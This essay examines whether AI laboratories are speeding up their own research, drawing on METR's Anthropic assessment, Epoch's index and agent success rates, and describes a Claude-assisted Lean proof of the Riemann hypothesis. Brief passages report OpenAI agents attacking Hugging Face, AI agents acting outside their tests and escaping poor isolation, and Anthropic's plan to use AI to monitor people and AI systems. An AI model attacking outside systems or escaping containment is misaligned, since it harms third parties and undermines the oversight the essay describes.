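Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers often need experience of real use to make a system more capable. Driverless cars improved through years of cautious driving on public roads, and no laboratory could have produced that experience in a month. If AI research also depends on lessons from hospitals, courts and building sites, slow adoption will hold back the laboratories too. But if laboratories can make most of the important improvements using their own tests, they could keep advancing despite slow adoption and develop systems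 far more capable than any the rest of society has adopted.

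## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Whether laboratories can get far ahead of everyone else depends on how much using AI speeds up their own research. The two questions are whether AI is improving faster than it used to and whether AI's own work is the reason. A company can also speed up by hiring more people, buying more chips or inventing a better training method, but none of these is AI improving itself. The self-improvement test therefore counts only AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up that comes from AI doing the research.

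### Two measures of the pace

Any single test of AI soon stops being useful, because early models score close to zero on it and a few years later the best ones get nearly everything right. To avoid this problem, the research group Epoch AI combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates each test's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

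Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola (the shape that leads to a finite-time singularity), to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts held-back results. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented the way these models are trained, so this is not much evidence of AI improving itself. Epoch has measured growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the best public scores show one clear speed-up, in 2024, and no obvious second one by this September.

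The index has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether going from 150 to 160 is as big an improvement as going from 130 to 140. Yet any statement that progress has "doubled" assumes that such gains can be compared.

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, human working time. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 per cent. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the organisation's January 2026 update, puts the more recent doubling time at about three and a half months, which means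 horizons grow roughly tenfold a year instead of about threefold.

This measure has now reached its limit. In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its own test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Identifying a cause would also require evidence from inside a company, which neither measure provides.

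### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November, The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* reported that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast as a year earlier, that more computing power for training could not explain this, and that AI had been getting better at helping the company. The article draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is confident in the claim about computing power but much less certain how large the speed-up was and how much AI contributed to it.

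METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a long list of what Anthropic let them see, including test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trains its models, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

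METR's main calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare how fast the scores of the company's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering the other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

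Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card (a technical report published with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models the public has not seen, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. thezvi thinks someone looking only at the released models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace.

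Anthropic kept increasing the computing power it uses for training, and this surely contributed to its progress. But METR found that Anthropic did not increase this power faster than before, which rules out a simple explanation for the faster results.

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and believes other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is close to the figure Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecasts forward.

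The confidence interval covers uncertainty in fitting the scores, but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. METR says its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look fast. The estimate could be too low if the automation of further research tasks is already adding to the speedup.

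Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that it said could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap". His argument is reasonable, but the cuts leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

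There is some reason to trust that judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. According to thezvi, METR's team also had not expected to find much acceleration, so their expectations probably didn't bias them towards finding it.

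### A late arrival or a feedback loop?

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had already offered less dramatic explanations for the jump in Anthropic's scores in spring 2026. He pointed out that one result should hardly move a trend, that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have been catching up, and that the company might have trained an unusually large model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A large model brings future progress forward, but a company can't make the same leap every few months. Todd also considered a feedback loop but did not think it was the cause.

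METR's data weaken two of these explanations, because several more models are now on the faster trend and training computing power did not start growing faster. The catching-up explanation is harder to dismiss, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist develops it into a more specific argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*.

The slope of the Epoch index doubled in 2024, and nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration came from OpenAI, whose reasoning models overtook everyone else's and so set the industry's trend. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year. Their progress sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, then followed another fairly straight line. On this reading, each company sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents of that time weren't good enough. Anthropic's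 speed-up could therefore also have come from large-scale reasoning training, a year after OpenAI's.

This explanation fits late 2025 well, and METR partly agrees, since it also thinks other causes mattered a lot then. The disagreement is about 2026. If reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's scores should stay on their new trend line or eventually fall below it. If AI is the cause and keeps getting better at research, the line should get steeper. A year of noisy scores from one company is not enough to tell which cause is right.

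OpenAI's scores might be more useful here. Its researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents can double the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. nostalgebraist sees only one speed-up in OpenAI's public scores. This is evidence against AI being the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but it isn't decisive, because that acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included, and nobody outside OpenAI has the same data for its unreleased models.

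### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated research, which applies if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the doubling requires Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

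Anthropic's position changed several times during 2026. In February, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported it. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which also saw a private version of that report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

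In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling. On 10 November, it said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

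It is reasonable to count expectations as evidence, because a model's scores arrive after the research that produced it, and a company that waits for them will discover an acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had once recognized an acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The filing is also not neutral, because companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose risks, and investors like to hear that a company's research is speeding up.

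### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought.

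Earlier figures have similar problems. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents existed, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased output fourfold, and the company thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

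Estimates of how much AI helps depend on whether they measure speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools made them three times as fast (the median answer), but that the value of their work had risen only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Someone who finishes three scripts in the time one used to take has tripled their speed, but the extra two may add little value. METR employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, which METR suspects is because they know about its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

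Randomized experiments on AI's productivity benefits have become harder to run. METR had been randomly deciding whether developers could use AI on each task, but METR (2026) found that developers were now leaving out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Because AI helps most on the omitted tasks, the experiment underestimates the benefit, whereas the surveys probably overestimate it.

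### The arithmetic of partly automated work

Even if the 12-fold figure were right, it would not mean that the laboratory as a whole was 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 80 hours of the work tenfold. That work now takes eight hours and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI made its part instant, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up could never be more than fivefold. Computer engineers call this principle Amdahl's law.

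| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 per cent | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 | 20 |

The polls can be consistent with METR's estimate if AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI speeds up about 55 per cent of the work 12-fold and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes twice as fast. The remaining 45 per cent might be spent waiting for training runs or access to the company's chips, or discussing what a result means.

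The first row of the table uses a figure from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which classifies the company's AI research by how much of it Claude does. The share that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they call for caution. But even if the ratings are accurate and Claude did all that work instantly, the direct effect would be to make research only about 1.4 times as fast. Most of a doubling in speed would have to come from Claude helping with the work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant.

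The arithmetic is based on a fixed amount of work, but in research the amount often changes. With cheap agents, a team can try 50 versions of an experiment instead of only the two most promising. The team finishes no sooner but may find something better, and the table leaves out this kind of gain.

The table also shows why a modest speed-up today is poor evidence that the speed-up will stay modest. If AI takes no time over its share of the work, raising that share from 50 to 80 per cent increases the overall speed from 2 to 5 times the original, while raising it from 80 to 95 per cent increases the speed from 5 to 20 times. Most of the acceleration will therefore come near the end if laboratories can automate the last few tasks, but otherwise those tasks will limit the overall speed indefinitely.

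### How much research agents can finish

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The claim rests on the company's own measurements. A follow-up, *Research acceleration*, gives estimated success rates for agents working alone. Between March and October, these rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

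An AI "intern" said to do several days' work fails at more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon. Both claims may be true, since the intern works under direction and the percentages are for agents working alone. But "intern" suggests more independence than the percentages support.

These percentages also help explain why Ramez Naam, who has argued that benchmarks greatly exaggerate AI's abilities on real work, sees slow progress where others see fast progress. Drawing a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two figures for each month gives a rough time horizon. At a 50 per cent success rate, the horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. At an 80 per cent success rate, it rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16, which was also Naam's estimate. Two points a month are very little data, and the 80 per cent figures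 lie well outside the range of tasks that OpenAI reported. Still, the pattern is plausible. Agents now often succeed at long tasks they used to fail, but they are not yet much more reliable on short ones.

Which of the two matters more depends on how quickly a researcher can spot failures. If the researcher can see at once that an agent's code doesn't work, a 46 per cent success rate is very useful, because they can discard the failures and run the agent again, but the same rate is nearly worthless if checking takes as long as doing the work. Naam's stricter standard fits the second kind of task, and a laboratory has many tasks of both kinds.

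OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team of 100 would give up 40 people to keep its agents, it values them as much as at least two-thirds more staff for the remaining 60. These are still opinions, but people probably think harder about a trade-off than about a Slack poll, and the implied gain from the headcount answer is much closer to METR's estimate than to a 12-fold gain.

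In all of these tasks, someone else sets the goal. Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to judge the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the companies have since released better models. But unlike most of the laboratories' figures, these results were judged by independent experts.

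### What people still do in the laboratories

In OpenAI's breakdown by type of task, agents succeed 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, which mostly means watching graphs and logs for problems. They succeed 35 per cent of the time at launching a run and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. People therefore still do much of the difficult engineering, and they also choose research goals and interpret results.

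According to McCandlish, METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Which contributions these are is not public, and a few may matter far more than the rest. If one idea in a hundred accounted for half of a year's progress, and only people had ideas of that kind, AI could do 99 per cent of the work, measured in hours, and a laboratory without people would still lose half of its progress.

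Some of the human work is new. OpenAI's researchers spent 77 per cent more documented working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, and the growth picked up after its agents attacked Hugging Face. As agents do more, people have more to supervise. Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people might struggle to understand or control them. In response, it plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, so people would depend on AI for part of the supervision as well.

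### Measurements that would show a closed loop

A doubled pace does not mean the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' threshold also requires progress to keep accelerating without extra staff or computing power. Every leading company is still adding both, so nobody has seen whether progress would keep accelerating without them.

The effect of computing power is especially difficult to separate out because agents run on chips too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Usage at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day, more than double the September figure. METR has ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the speed-up at Anthropic, but a laboratory could also speed up by devoting more chips to its agents. That would count as a contribution from AI, but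 it could level off as soon as the spending did. A good measurement would also have to hold the agents' computing power constant.

It would also need to cover more than one change of pace. METR's study puts Anthropic's speed at 1 before October 2025 and 1.9 after. If the next figure, adjusted for staff and chips, is still 1.9, AI or something else has sped the company up once, whereas a figure around 3.6 would mean the gains are compounding. The interval on the present figure is wide, from 1.5 to 2.8, so a next figure of 2.3 would be consistent with either explanation, and it may take two or three more generations of models to tell.

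Companies could learn more quickly by limiting their own researchers' access to AI. Randomizing individual tasks no longer works well, because developers hold back the ones they dread doing without AI, but a company could randomly assign whole teams to use an older model for a few months. Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models is close to such an experiment. If the newest model drives progress, the company's researchers should find more improvements in the weeks after the wait than during it. Two weeks is probably too short to show this, since researchers can keep using the previous model and save their best ideas for the new one. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would allow a much better comparison. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify that it is waiting. Outsiders couldn't verify any results either.

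thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It changes smoothly and does not depend on a set of exam questions that models will soon master. However, it does not measure the effects of any later training, including the reasoning training that may explain Anthropic's speed-up.

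The most convincing evidence about the human share of the work would come from a larger version of the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Agents would choose their own research questions, and outside experts would judge the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. If the agents' choices led to better models as often as those of a laboratory's best researchers, the strongest remaining argument that AI development needs people would no longer hold.

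Outsiders will also need to repeat METR's study, ideally without the company controlling what they can publish. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence, and thezvi supports the idea. Evidence from OpenAI would be even more useful. If OpenAI's unreleased models have also started to improve twice as fast, more than a year after its reasoning models arrived, nostalgebraist's explanation will be much harder to defend.

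## Do machines surpass people, and can people still follow them?

A laboratory's speed is only indirect evidence of whether its models are better than its researchers. Mathematics offers more direct evidence, because some of its problems have gone unsolved for more than a century and a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. A proof can also pass every check before anyone understands it, so mathematics is also a good test of whether people can still follow what machines do.

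On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. This result led Elon Musk to declare that superintelligence had arrived. The proof was 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

### The problem and a failed attempt in August

The hypothesis is about prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates how many primes are below a given number. For one million, it gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498.

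In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected errors like this one to the points where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. Some of these zeros are the negative even integers, which are easy to account for. Riemann proposed that all the others lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. If he was right, the formula's error below a number x is never much larger than the square root of x. For one million, a known form of the bound allows an error of about 550, and the actual error is 130. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that depend on the hypothesis being true.

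Anthropic had reported in August that Claude tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis but produced a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That judgement was fair, but it was out of date about three months later.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude supplied

Alpöge began in earnest on 6 October, according to the timeline in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He chose the approach. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers, but his proof used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The transformations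 are theta lifts, and Claude suggested using about √X of them, where X is roughly the size of the numbers under study. The main breakthrough came on 15 November, and by the next day the argument also covered a more general version of the hypothesis.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes grow barely faster than √x across long stretches of the number line. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would contradict this bound. The third rules out zeros to the left as well, using a symmetry of the zeta function that pairs each zero on one side of the line with a zero on the other.

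Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of its central ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. As a very simple example, a positive whole number smaller than 1,000 cannot be divisible by 1,000. The proof constructs far more complicated objects that are highly divisible, then limits how large they can be.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that he has only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He took his account of those parts from a machine-written summary and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense".

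### What the checkers certified

Alpöge released no written paper, only code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel tests each step against basic logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel uses none of the statistical guesswork of a language model.

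The kernel confirms only that the code proves the theorem as the code defines it. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, answered all four. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the language, endorsed the statement, as did the Mathlib Initiative.)

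1. Does the formal statement match the real problem? Alpöge used the version already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier, so it is very unlikely that anyone tailored it to this proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
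3. Does it prove the right theorem? Somewhere in 17 million lines, a proof could redefine the zeta function as something simpler. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the official statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them also carry a mathematical guarantee, which takes set theory for granted, that no invalid argument can get through.

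Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three. An older release of the faster checker gave no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof, but the newer version accepted the proof. Sutherland also found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code does not assume the hypothesis or an equivalent at the start.

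The joint statement expresses "full confidence" only in the proof of the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems, including a generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are functions similar to the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. Sutherland and the number theorist Michael Rubinstein each checked all five theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports no errors. The generalized version therefore has strong independent support, even though the joint statement does not cover it. However, mathematicians also use its name for claims about much larger families of functions, which this proof does not settle.

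On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension to two families of larger number systems. Its code compiles but takes three outside theorems as assumptions. Root.cz reported that someone still had to check that those assumptions exactly match the published theorems.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The original code was about seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one of its 175,187 files contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Volunteers tried to delete the unused parts, but they could remove only about 8 per cent of the code, and their version never compiled.

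Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted two much shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable and another of about 76,000. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify, and then packed the result up again. Some parts needed new arguments. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and all six kernels he used accepted it.

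Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the shorter versions, while people gave direction and advice. At the time of release, no mathematician had read the new proof all the way through.

Written explanations are less advanced. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a draft he wrote with the help of three AI systems, reduces the problem to thirteen statements and does not prove any of them outright. By 1 December, other projects had produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, largely with AI, and no independent person had fully reviewed either one. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge was joking when he gave a figure of more than 250,000 pages for a written version, and he apologized for it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal has yet published a complete readable account. By 4 December, the Clay Mathematics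 Institute had not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for a solution.

### OpenAI's manuscripts and the fluid equations

The proof followed a rush of other results. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October include a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zeros lie beyond some line slightly to the right of Riemann's. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls that proof "a colossal shock", though researchers who analysed it found many familiar ideas in new combinations. Keating considers the proof of the full hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

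Outsiders have checked OpenAI's manuscripts much less thoroughly than Alpöge's proof. The company provided Lean proofs for many of them and said the results without one could contain errors. Even a Lean proof has to pass the tests on Buzzard's list, and he noted on 12 November that nobody had yet run those tests on many of the October results.

OpenAI's best-known claim before that was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model liquids and gases. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which would be a singularity in the strict sense. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related papers on forced fluid equations, and a dispute over credit followed.

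OpenAI's result came with a written proof and a Lean proof. According to Torres, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof could therefore be valid even if the written one has a gap. A mathematician who reads only the written proof is following an argument that no computer has checked.

Alpöge and Buckmaster returned to the subject on 20 November with a 79-page paper claiming that the speed can become infinite with no outside force. The proof depends on a numerical certificate, which they had not yet released when Hindustan Times published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* about a week later.

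### Checking a proof and understanding it

For most of the history of mathematics, the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning, so anyone who confirmed a theorem also learned why it was true. Computers began to separate checking from understanding decades ago. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer work through well over a thousand cases. They understood their method but could not have checked that many cases themselves. Alpöge, by contrast, has published a proof whose ideas he partly does not understand.

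The Fields Medal winner James Maynard was "super excited" about the solution but found AI's part in it "slightly unsatisfying", according to IBTimes Australia. Before the Lean community finished its checks, he put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 per cent. Brian Conrad of Stanford, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad is not neutral, since he supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, whose rival proof came out on the same day.

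Others doubt that the code is a proper proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng makes a similar point in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, comparing the result to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement but not mountaineering.

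These objections explain why mathematicians feel cheated, but they are much weaker reasons to treat the hypothesis as still open. The hundreds of theorems that assumed it no longer need the assumption, and a mathematician can rely on them without knowing anything about theta lifts. But checking the proof does not by itself provide new methods. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, hopes the proof will complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". People have to be able to read the proof to use it that way.

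### Is this the limit that Vinge described?

Vernor Vinge thought that people could not follow superhuman minds, just as they cannot see into a black hole. The Riemann proof only partly fits this description. Few experts foresaw when it would arrive, and Keating had not expected to see even the weaker quasi-Riemann result in his lifetime. But most number theorists already believed the hypothesis, so only the date and the method surprised them.

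Much of the proof's obscurity also seems to have come from how Claude first wrote it, since the code shrank by 99.6 per cent in five days. The shorter of the two long written accounts is 1,155 pages, not much longer than Masullo's 940-page human-written draft. Mathematicians do read works that long, though slowly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. So far, this is evidence of a delay in understanding, and nobody has shown that any part of the proof is permanently beyond people.

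A delay could still be serious if machines keep producing results faster than people can understand them. If a specialist needed two months to understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, the whole set would take about 120 years. The world's mathematicians could divide that work among themselves once, but if a similar batch arrived every month, they would fall further behind. Mathematics would then come close to meeting Jack Clark's definition of the singularity, in which science advances faster than people can make sense of the results.

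The response to Masullo's draft suggests that machines already have an advantage in finding problems in a draft. Masullo wrote it without AI over almost 12 years. Conrad, an expert, had been reading it for months and considered it credible, without major gaps. About eight hours after posting it, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil added that several people had reported problems, which AI models had helped them find. If the problems are real, people using AI found them within about eight hours, after Conrad had missed them in months of reading.

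AI can also help people catch up, and models have done much of the work on the existing explanations of the Riemann proof. But no kernel can check whether ordinary prose is correct, let alone whether it helps readers understand the proof. A clear written account may describe a different argument from the one the computer accepted, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows. Unless someone compares the prose with the code, people who depend on such accounts have to trust the machine about the argument they want to understand.

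Musk has also pointed to incidents in which AI agents acted outside their tests, which some people take as a sign that humans are losing control. The Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that the incidents show poor security, since isolating untrusted software is routine for people who know how.

### How much of the achievement was Claude's

Yates thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in about six weeks, after mathematicians had failed to do so for 167 years. But Alpöge steered the work, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Claude had also failed on the problem in August.

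On this evidence, a mathematician with Claude can outperform every mathematician without it. Vinge called that kind of partnership intelligence amplification. Anthropic could test how much Alpöge contributed by giving the same model the hypothesis without mentioning Stepanov or theta lifts.

OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what a machine can do alone. According to Torres's summary of a *Quanta* report, the release contains 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. A person still chose the problems, but the model needed no guidance for most of the proofs. However, these results have been checked the least, and the most thoroughly checked result was also the one with the most human guidance.

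Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's job. Riemann posed the problem, and other people wrote its formal statement and the 1969 proof that Alpöge took as his model. The ability to choose worthwhile questions is harder to test than the ability to prove theorems, because no program can check whether a conjecture will still matter in 50 years.

### The uneven profile

Vinge's test requires machines to exceed people across intellectual work, so even clear superiority in mathematics would not satisfy it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that AI systems are very good at tasks such as coding and mathematical proofs, but their common-sense reasoning is "really not so good". GPT-6 Astra's weak score on everyday inferences from pictures and videos supports his view.

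OpenAI's own results show a similar contrast. In the month it published the 722 manuscripts, its agents, working alone, still failed at most research tasks that would take a person an afternoon. The two results come from different systems and cannot measure the same ability, but anyone who knew only about the manuscripts would probably have guessed a much lower failure rate.

Some weaknesses are disappearing quickly. The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system works out unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. In July, the best model scored about 30 per cent on the latest version. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context. An argument against machine superiority that relies on one low score may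 therefore be out of date within a year. The gap between Astra's two results also makes it hard to tell how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

Weaknesses in other areas may last longer because those areas differ from mathematics. In mathematics, a model can try thousands of flawed arguments without harm because Lean rejects them. If only one attempt in 1,000 works and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is more than 99 per cent. A system that is nearly always wrong can therefore be excellent at proving theorems, provided that it has enough computing power for that many attempts.

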